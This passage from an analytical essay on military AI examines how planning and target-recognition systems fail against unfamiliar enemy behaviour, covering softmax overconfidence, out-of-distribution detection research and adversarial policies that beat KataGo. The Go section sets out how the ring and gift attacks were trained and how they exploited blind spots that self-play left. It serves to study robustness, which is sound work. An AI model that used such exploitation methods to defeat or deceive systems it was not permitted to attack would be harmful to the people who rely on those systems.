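The scoring used in training also reflects assumptions about the enemy. COA-GPT's points were used only to evaluate its plans, but in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and repeats those that score well, the system would learn to act in ways that earn those points. Pulling four units back over a bridge loses 40 points, so a system trained this way would tend to avoid a feigned retreat unless the trap worked often enough for it to discover the benefit. Developers often train systems through self-play, where both sides learn by fighting each other. If the red force is scored the same way, it will seldom feign a retreat either, and the blue force will get little practice against one.

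Other scores reward doctrine directly. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) presents COA-Bench, a small test suite for comparing planning methods. It plays blue plans against red ones and also rates "doctrinal coherence" with a rubric inspired by FM 3-0, the US Army's main manual on operations. Reporting this rating separately does little harm, since readers can see when a plan follows doctrine but loses. If developers used it as a training reward, the system would learn to prefer orthodox plans, and a red force trained under the same rubric would learn to fight like the US Army. Vidra and Kanhai also found that an early version stored each scenario's description but never used it, so changing the scenario would not have changed the plans.

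### Guarding the north

How often each enemy plan appears in training can matter as much as anything above. Suppose a tool must defend a position that the enemy can attack from the north or the south. In training, the enemy attacks north in 90 per cent of runs. The tool can guard the north or split its force, with these losses:

| | Attack from north | Attack from south | Average in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
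| Guard the north | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Split the force | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average loss from guarding the north is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. A tool trained to minimise average loss therefore learns to guard the north, which is the right choice if the enemy keeps attacking in the same proportions. An enemy who knows the north is guarded will attack the south and inflict a loss of 8 every time. Planning for the worst case would mean splitting the force and accepting a loss of 2.

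Guarding the north is better than splitting only while southern attacks make up less than 25 per cent of the total, because 0.25 × 8 = 2. If whoever set up the simulation had chosen 70/30 instead of 90/10, guarding the north would have lost 2.4 on average and the tool would have learned to split, even though the real enemy was the same. The Korean design could go wrong here even with a perfect estimate of the odds, because a wargame against only the most likely plan would show a loss of 0 for guarding the north and 2 for splitting, and would leave out the loss of 8 if the attack came from the south.

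Retraining on new attacks helps, but perhaps slowly. Suppose a tool learned from 100 runs, ten of them with attacks from the south, and the enemy now attacks only from the south. After 20 more attacks, the southern share is 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent, at which point the tool rates its current deployment and a split force equally. By then losses total 160, compared with 40 if the force had been split. If the original data held 10,000 simulated runs with the same southern share, reaching 25 per cent would take 2,000 real attacks. A large simulated dataset can therefore make a tool slower to learn from real attacks. Giving recent attacks more weight would speed up learning, but it would also let the enemy steer the tool with a few small attacks in the north.

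In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on military decision-making, Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) argues that capable enemies study how their opponents collect and analyse intelligence, and drop their own patterns once these become apparent. Records of the old patterns then lose their value, as they did when the rock, paper, scissors player switched to scissors. Even if the enemy did attack in the north nine times in ten, it may attack elsewhere once the tool has moved all the defenders there.

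The enemy may be able to find this out just by watching where the troops go, though a stolen copy of the software would help. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that a given set of data often has only one "best" model, which makes it a predictable single point of failure. They recommend using several different models and rebuilding them regularly. That should protect against quirks of any one model, but it would not help much in the example, because different models trained on the same 90/10 runs would probably all produce plans that guard the north.

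### The case for expecting the usual

However, a commander with a workable old method has good reason to use it. Armies train, buy equipment and stockpile supplies to fight according to their doctrine, and large units can do well under fire only what they have practised. A new tactic takes time to teach and may confuse the troops. Gallitelli criticises COA-GPT, but he calls the study of enemy doctrine and recent operations the foundation of military intelligence. He also cites a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which the analyst Christopher Lawrence used to show that measures such as force ratios help to explain results.

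Ignoring the enemy's past behavior can also increase losses. Over 100 attacks in the old proportions, guarding the north loses 80 and splitting the force loses 200. A staff that prepared equally for every imaginable attack would be weak everywhere. Scouts also use templates to decide where to look first, and finding no artillery where the template places it is a clue. Orthodox plans can do well, too. When Huang and colleagues had a language model rank seven plans on paper, it placed one built on a standard tactical template second, and that plan came third in simulation. The method was less reliable for another plan that looked reasonable in writing. The model ranked it fourth, but it finished sixth in simulation, with severe losses.

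Ogîgău-Neamțiu's condition for trusting such systems is that the setting resembles the training data and the probabilities stay stable. In the example, whether they stay stable depends largely on how hard it is for the enemy to change its attack. Moving from north to south lets it do 8 more units of damage. If the southern route needs a new bridge and months of training that together outweigh this gain, the enemy will probably keep attacking north even if it knows exactly what the tool will do. The past is also a better guide when the enemy cannot see the defence, or sees it too late to respond. The possible loss also has to be tolerable. If a southern attack did more than 20 units of damage instead of 8, splitting the force would be the better choice at 90/10, even if the enemy's behaviour did not change.

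Of the two rules in the Korean example, the one about artillery does better by this standard than the one about putting command posts on high ground. Artillery behind a hill is hidden from observers on the ground in front of it, whatever the army's doctrine, so that habit should be fairly durable, although drones have made it less useful. Gallitelli mentions Ukraine's attacks on Russian headquarters, which gave rise to the phrase "graveyard of command posts". Any army that followed that war has a reason to move its headquarters somewhere less obvious, and moving a headquarters is much easier than retraining a division. A model trained on the older doctrine would still predict a command post on the hill.

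## The Air Force target recogniser: why the unfamiliar is classified as known

A US Air Force experiment showed that a change of view can make an AI fail badly at identifying objects a sensor has already detected, even though this task looks easier than guessing where an enemy will put its headquarters. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the experiment in 2021, and Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

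The experimental program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile, which its sensor viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using data from a second sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence implied that it would be right 90 per cent of the time. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

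Military Times was still citing the test in 2026, but the public account omits the sample size and the list of answers the program could choose from. If there were four equally common options, guessing would also have scored 25 per cent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered the accuracy. The gap between the program's accuracy and its confidence is more informative than either figure alone. If the program had reported 25 per cent confidence when its accuracy fell to 25 per cent, users would at least have had a warning.

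This was the mildest of the three kinds of novelty described earlier, a familiar object under new conditions. Adding images taken from above may be of limited help, for a reason given by Jatho, Fox and Kroll (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, an essay for the US Naval Institute. A model that trains on one kind of image distortion, such as dirt on the lens, can match people on that distortion without getting better at any other. Jatho and colleagues were responding to an Army general who could not imagine a recogniser failing to beat 90 per cent on the flash cards used to test gunners. They object that such success rates come from experiments of limited scope, and write that the system will give guidance even when no known pattern applies.

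### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a similar failure in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA was developing a sensor to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch it without setting it off, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

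A person detector classifies each part of a scene as either "person" or "no person". A box moving across a field had few of the features the detector had learned from walking Marines, so it was classified as "no person", along with trees and empty ground. Such a missed detection is harder to notice than the wrong identifications that the unfamiliar view produced in the Air Force test.

Scharre cautions that the test does not indicate what AI could do even by 2023. The Marines had also supplied the training data themselves and knew what was in it, an advantage most enemies lack. An enemy would normally have to find the gaps by trial and error, or by studying which of its units got hit.

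### Recognisers in the field

The recognisers in the Maven system had the same weakness. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reports that more than half of their detections were wrong in early use in Somalia. They were still useful at times, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

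The Ukrainian case also shows how quickly algorithms can be repaired. Manson told Jon Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that American staff gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. By May 2022, Kraus writes, the Army corps using Maven was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. The repair worked because the staff knew what they were looking for and had many examples to photograph. A single algorithm may need 10,000 labelled images, and staff are unlikely to have that many of an enemy's new weapon before its first use.

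The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Manson says automatic target recognition has not been successful on the drones she investigated. She attributes much of the trouble to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software onto many types of drone, so not all of it is evidence against recognition itself. Algorithms trained on a large amount of data from the Indo-Pacific could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, as developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

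Secrecy makes the accuracy of the current versions hard to judge. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that the number of strikes its algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. It describes one such strike in 2019, during the raid that targeted the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack in which two men died and a third lost his arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was right, the recogniser correctly identified a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside it.

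### From an image to a percentage

A recogniser processes an image in several stages, each of which produces a list of numbers. Early stages respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns, perhaps a turret or a row of wheels. The numbers in the last list are the image's features. A feature is typically high when its pattern is present and near zero otherwise.

The model then works out a score for each class it knows, by multiplying every feature by a learned weight and adding up the results. In the "tank" score, a turret might have a large positive weight and wheels a negative one. Engineers call these scores logits. They can take any value, so a last step, the softmax formula, converts them into percentages:

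*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*_K))

Here *z*ₖ is the score for class *k*, *K* is the number of classes and *p*ₖ is the resulting probability. Because the formula divides each term by the sum of all the terms, the probabilities always add up to one.

Suppose a clear photograph of a tank scores 9 for tank, 6 for truck and 5 for missile launcher. Softmax gives "tank" about 94 per cent. Now suppose the model sees a combine harvester for the first time, and the scores are 2, −1 and −2. All three are much lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so "tank" again gets about 94 per cent. Changing every score by the same amount multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels out. The percentage therefore measures how much better "tank" fits than the other classes on the list, regardless of whether any of them fits well.

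A system like this is a closed-set classifier, meaning that it must assign every input to one of a fixed list of known classes. Its 94 per cent is best read as meaning that the object is probably a tank if it belongs to one of the three classes. Every training image does belong to one of them, so training never penalises the model for ignoring the possibility that an object belongs to none.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

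Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common family of networks generally becomes highly confident, rather than undecided, when inputs are far enough from the training data. These networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input.

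The proof multiplies almost any input by larger and larger numbers. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others keeps growing. With two classes, if one score rises by 0.5 per step and the other by 0.2, the gap after 10 steps is 3 and softmax assigns the leading class 95 per cent. After 20 steps the gap is 6 and the leading class has 99.8 per cent, although the input is now twice as far from anything the model has seen.

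Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can get from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem may matter more for a planning tool whose inputs are counts, speeds or distances. Some designs avoid high confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues show that a network which scores inputs by their closeness to stored examples gives all classes roughly equal probability there. They also trained ordinary networks to give all classes equal probability on images of noise, which lowered confidence on many unrelated images with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

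For images, a simpler explanation probably matters more. A model learns features that separate its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog matches the features that separate trucks from cars. A missile seen from above could have matched the wrong features in the same way, but nobody has published enough about the Air Force program to establish whether this happened there.

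### Three enemy plans and a missing fourth

Similar arithmetic applies to tactics. A tool that ranks enemy plans by probability, like the Korean design, splits the probability among the plans on its list. Suppose the list has three plans, all equally likely beforehand, and the staff track ten signs, such as whether bridging equipment has moved. Bayes' rule multiplies each plan's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability that the plan would produce the observed signs, and then divides by the sum of these products for all three plans.

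| Enemy plan | Likelihood of the signs | Result with three plans | Result with "some other plan" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack in the north | 0.0004 | 93% | 20% |
| Attack in the south | 0.00002 | 5% | 1% |
| Withdrawal | 0.00001 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Some other plan | 0.01 | not listed | 79% |

With three plans, the northern attack gets 0.0004 ÷ 0.00043, or 93 per cent. A low likelihood is not alarming in itself, because any exact combination of ten signs is fairly improbable. But if a real northern attack typically produces signs with a likelihood of about 0.02, the observed signs are 50 times less probable than usual under the best-fitting plan, and even less probable under the other two. Dividing by the total removes this information, so a commander sees only the 93 per cent.

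The last column adds "some other plan" with a prior of 5 per cent and a likelihood of 0.01, and divides the remaining 95 per cent equally among the three known plans. The unknown plan contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, while the known plans together contribute 0.317 × 0.00043, or about 0.000136. The unknown plan's probability is therefore 0.0005 ÷ 0.000636, or 79 per cent. With the same observations, the probability of the northern attack falls from near certainty to one in five.

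### Where the 0.01 could come from

The prior of 5 per cent is a judgement, but a staff could defend it by counting how often past enemies did something not on the list. The likelihood is much harder to defend, because it is the probability of these signs under a plan that nobody has described. It also strongly affects the result, since lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the unknown plan's probability to 27 per cent, and lowering it to 0.0001 reduces that probability to less than 4 per cent.

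One answer is to treat every combination of signs as equally likely under the unknown plan. Ten yes-or-no signs have 1,024 combinations, so each gets a probability of slightly less than 0.001, and the unknown plan ends up with about 26 per cent. With 20 signs, however, each combination would get about one in a million. The likelihoods of the known plans would fall too, but not necessarily by the same factor, so the staff could change the result just by lengthening the checklist. The assumption is also unrealistic, because a real plan makes some combinations of signs more likely than others.

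More data on the known plans can't supply the number either. Li and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule requires the ratio between an input's probability under the unfamiliar source and its probability under the familiar one, and that knowing only the second generally reveals nothing about the ratio. A perfect record of northern attacks would show how unusual the present signs are for a northern attack, but not how likely they would be under something else.

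The staff could instead collect examples of "other", from past surprises or from officers paid to invent them. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach on images. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples for an extra class of unfamiliar things. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble cups. An "other" category filled with old surprises would probably catch new ones of the same sort. The American board's table of explanations had the same limit in the RYAN case, because it had no row for an explanation that nobody had imagined.

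The staff could also do without the 0.01 by checking how often northern attacks, recorded or simulated, produce signs with a probability as low as 0.0004. If that happens once in 200 cases, the tool could report that the signs fit no listed plan well. It would then raise a false alarm in one northern attack out of 200, and it could not estimate how probable a new plan is. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since any figure for the new plan would be largely invented.

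### Teaching a classifier to say "none of these"

Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "none of the known classes". The simplest method rejects any input whose highest softmax probability falls below some threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not stop "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but get confident labels from a network. The paper's alternative, OpenMax, compares an input's scores with the typical scores of each known class and assigns some probability to "unknown" when the input's scores are far from the typical ones.

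Another method uses the highest raw score before softmax. In the earlier example this was 9 for the tank and 2 for the harvester, a difference that softmax discarded. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared several such methods on photograph collections, treating some classes as known and holding back others as new. The scores below are the chance that a method rates a random new image as stranger than a random known one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

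| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest raw score | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Distance from known classes | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The raw score does best or ties for best, but its lead over softmax is small. New objects in real photographs evidently tend to lower the scores and narrow the gaps between them, so the harvester is an extreme case. The distance method measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each known class. It does little better than chance on two of the four collections, although it sounds the most like a test for novelty.

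Dietterich and Guyer explain these results with their familiarity hypothesis, which holds that the successful methods detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In one of their networks, images of known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images of new classes only about 6. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features responded to it. Weaker responses from these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's novelty scores for the new images.

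If the hypothesis is right, the detector should make two kinds of error. It should raise false alarms when part of a familiar object is hidden. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the detector's performance score fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. A tank under a camouflage net could therefore look as strange as a new type of vehicle. The detector should also miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates its usual features and keeps the familiarity score high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately.

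The hypothesis may also explain why this kind of alarm would not have caught the Marines. A man under a box lacks the familiar features of a person, but so does an ordinary box, and an alarm that responded to everything without those features would go off constantly.

A more promising remedy is to train on many more classes than the job requires. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on the 10 classes it had to know and 80 others, none of which appeared in the test. Its score for spotting new classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89. A military recogniser would learn tractors, cranes and buses along with tanks. Images of such civilian vehicles are much easier to get than images of an enemy's secret weapon. An average score can still be high when performance on some classes is poor. *GHOST* (2025), which presents a newer method, shows that performance can vary dramatically from one known class to another.

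### When detection can be learned at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines the conditions under which any algorithm could learn this task from known examples alone. The task is "learnable", roughly, if enough training data brings the algorithm's error as close as desired to the lowest error its type of classifier can reach, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

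Learning to separate known from unfamiliar inputs is provably impossible in general when the two overlap. Suppose a set of signs has a probability of 0.02 under both a known plan and a new one. The best answer is the known plan if the enemy uses the new plan in 1 per cent of cases, but "unfamiliar" if it does so in 60 per cent. The training data contain no cases of the new plan, so they can't show how often the enemy uses it, and more examples of the known plan will not help.

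Fang and colleagues found that, even without any overlap, detection is unlearnable for some types of classifier. For one standard type of network, it is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, though the number of possible images is enormous. In practical terms, they conclude that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

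Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think this theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results become positive when they relax the definition to let the number of examples needed differ from case to case. The resulting guarantee is real but weaker, and a staff that does not know which case it faces may not know whether it has enough examples.

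### The wrong question

Common detectors measure either whether the model is unsure which known label to choose or whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither measure establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. A model can be very unsure about an ordinary photograph because it contains two known objects, while a new object can look like a perfect example of a known class.

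They tested detectors of the first sort on 14 image models, setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed. For a recogniser that sees 1,000 objects a day, 10 of them new, these rates would mean about 50 false alarms and at most 4 correct ones. Kraus quotes Manson's account of an officer who used Maven and described agreeing with its detections in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Someone working at that pace is unlikely to examine 54 flags to find the 4 correct ones. People can also reject a correct warning, as Israeli officers did before 7 October 2023.

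Several popular improvements did not remove the problem. One uses many models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. But with more data on known classes, the models become more confident and agree more, even though new objects are no less common. Another trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of strange images. This improved detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10 per cent. A military recogniser trained this way might detect new vehicles better but be worse at recognising known ones in snow.

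The two aims conflict, and Li and colleagues want developers to decide which they need. In the Air Force test, a warning about the new angle would have been useful, but recognising the missile from above would have been better. But for a weapon of an unknown type, no label on the list is right, so a warning is the best possible output.

The detectors still have some value despite this criticism. The critics agree that training on many classes generally helps, although even the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, could not separate all new images from known ones. In the evidence from both sides, detectors do fairly well on things that look very different from the training data and badly on things that look similar.

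### New plans made of familiar parts

That pattern will often make an unfamiliar strategy hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of new categories that closely resemble known ones to get a known label with high confidence. Iran's mine-carrying artillery rockets could well be mislabelled in this way. Scoring each object separately helps when a new vehicle stands among known ones, but it would make an unfamiliar strategy even harder to detect, because every object would pass as known and the novelty lies in how the enemy uses them together.

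A detector could look for unfamiliar combinations of moves instead, but there are too many of them. If a database describes an operation as five moves in order, each from a list of 20, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. A set of 10,000 recorded exercises covers at most about 0.3 per cent of them. Most real operations would then count as new, including routine ones that differ from an old exercise only in the order of two supply runs. A useful detector would have to pick out the differences that change what the enemy can achieve. That requires some model of the enemy's purpose, which may itself be new.

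The enemy can also create the overlap between known and new cases that, as Fang and colleagues showed, prevents reliable detection. A photograph shows a new vehicle all at once, but a plan unfolds over days, and a competent commander will make the first days of a new plan look like the start of an old one. During that time the signs are equally probable under both plans, so no method can use them alone to tell which plan the enemy is following.

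Analysts can partly address this by listing in advance what a known plan requires and by when. If a northern attack needs bridging equipment at the river by the third day and none has arrived, they should judge that plan less likely. This applies the familiarity hypothesis to plans, because analysts are looking for the absence of something expected. The check works when the enemy leaves out an expected step. If the enemy makes every expected preparation and adds one unfamiliar move at the end, the check cannot detect the difference until that move has begun.

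## Go programs beaten by unfamiliar play

A commander who disguises a new plan as an old one relies on a weakness in the enemy's judgement. Such weaknesses are hard to measure in war because nobody can fight the same battle a thousand times, but researchers have come close to doing this in the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every legal move can be determined in advance. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a program that trains by playing has faced a hostile opponent from its first game. The best programs are also far stronger than any person. If skill and practice against hostile opponents were enough to protect a system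 from unfamiliar play, they should protect these programs. Unlike the Air Force test, the Go experiments come with game records, win rates over hundreds of games and the amount of computation each attack used.

### How self-play works

Most of these experiments use KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches promising continuations, using both outputs to decide which to follow further. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

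KataGo learns by self-play, in a repeated cycle:

1. The current network plays both sides of many games, with the search choosing the moves.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
3. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so each cycle tends to improve the network.

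In self-play, the program's own games determine which positions it trains on. Suppose the network wrongly rates some kind of position as safe. Training will correct the mistake only if games reach such positions and the side relying on them loses. But the opponent is a copy with the same mistaken rating, so that rating won't lead it to steer the game there. Such positions stay rare, and the mistake survives however many games the program plays.

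In theory, some versions of self-play avoid this. In rock, paper, scissors, if each new version of a player learns only to beat the latest one, it cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. *Fictitious* self-play trains each version against the average of all earlier opponents, and it provably approaches the unbeatable strategy of playing each move a third of the time. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies self-play to a task close to air defence, describes the same problem of fitting one opponent and forgetting how to beat older ones. Go looked less exposed to this problem. One argument was that, among strong players of real games, a player who beats the champion should usually also beat everyone the champion beats.

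### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues, who first circulated their result in 2022, trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could place stones or pass like any other player, and it did not tamper with KataGo's software or data. They kept KataGo frozen while the attacker learned, and they let the attacker's search query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

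The first attacker exploited something close to a loophole. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

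When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a much deeper problem. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which an amateur would do without much thought, but it doesn't and loses the whole ring. At 4,096 visits, where they estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, this attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

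The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so these players can't be ranked in a single order of strength. In the games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. As with the closed-set classifiers, high confidence did not indicate that the position was familiar.

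People can use the method too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Skilled players had used KataGo heavily as a training partner since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited these weaknesses, so all that use had not tested how the program performs in the worst case.

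### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, tested three ways to fix the problem in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They judged each fix by training new attackers against it, a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which the circular attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This was enough to reduce the original attacker's win rate to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 92 per cent of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy. The attack used about 8 per cent as much computing as the defence.

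A different kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions stops it from taking its compensation. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

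For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. Each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games, and it kept its resistance to earlier ones. But it remained vulnerable to attackers it had not met. One that trained without access to the intermediate defenders, using less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits.

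This attack was another variation on the ring. The variants differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. A person recognises the same trick each time and answers it the same way, but the network seems to have learned a separate answer for each variant it met. The defence also weakened the network's ordinary play. The original, undefended KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the ninth defender. A planning tool trained heavily on strange attacks might likewise become somewhat worse against ordinary ones.

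The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With heavy search, it reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, still beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

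Counting its earlier training against KataGo, that last attacker had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer program. The result therefore shows that changing the network did not remove the weakness, but not that the transformer was easy to beat. With the network type largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore.

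These attacks targeted networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo has changed since then. According to KataGo's training site, the current run has produced more than 106 million training games, and in August 2026 it switched to transformers, which are stronger for the same amount of computing. Greater strength is weak evidence that the new networks can resist the ring, given what happened to the earlier transformer. The strength ratings may also be slightly inflated, according to the site, because the networks have played only other KataGo networks.

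### What more search repaired

A natural response is to let the program search for longer. The table gives the attackers' win rates at three levels of search by the defender. A dash means Tseng and colleagues list no figure for that level in their main comparison.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
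| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | – | – | 78% |

More search clearly helps the defender. The attack's win rate against the ninth defender falls from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when that defender searches eight times as much. The 92 per cent win rate against KataGo's own defence must also come from a lower search level, since the strongest attacker in that group won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

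But searching more positions before each move takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version of KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, roughly a thousand times as many, it still lost more than a quarter of its games against an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested the undefended KataGo at up to ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and the original attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

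The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the capture is 40 moves away, the program can examine thousands of continuations and misjudge the final position in every one. More search helps most when a mistake is punished within a few moves, which is probably why the gift attack loses effectiveness faster than the ring as search increases. A military planning tool that simulates more battles before answering would have the same limitation if a model with the same blind spot scored all the simulations.

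### Minimax and exploitability

Win rates against particular attackers give only a partial view of how badly a strategy can fail. Game theory has a more exact measure. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss when the friendly side uses strategy *x* and the enemy uses *y*. The worst case for *x* is the largest loss that any enemy strategy can cause:

*W*(*x*) = max over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*)

A minimax strategy makes this worst case as small as possible. The loss it guarantees is

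*v* = min over *x* of *W*(*x*)

and the exploitability of any strategy is the difference between its own worst case and the best available one:

exploitability(*x*) = *W*(*x*) − *v*

In the earlier north/south example, the worst-case loss is 8 for guarding only the north and 2 for splitting the force, so the minimax value is 2. Guarding only the north therefore has an exploitability of 6, and splitting has 0. Mixing the two at random doesn't help, since any chance of guarding only the north raises the loss from a southern attack above 2.

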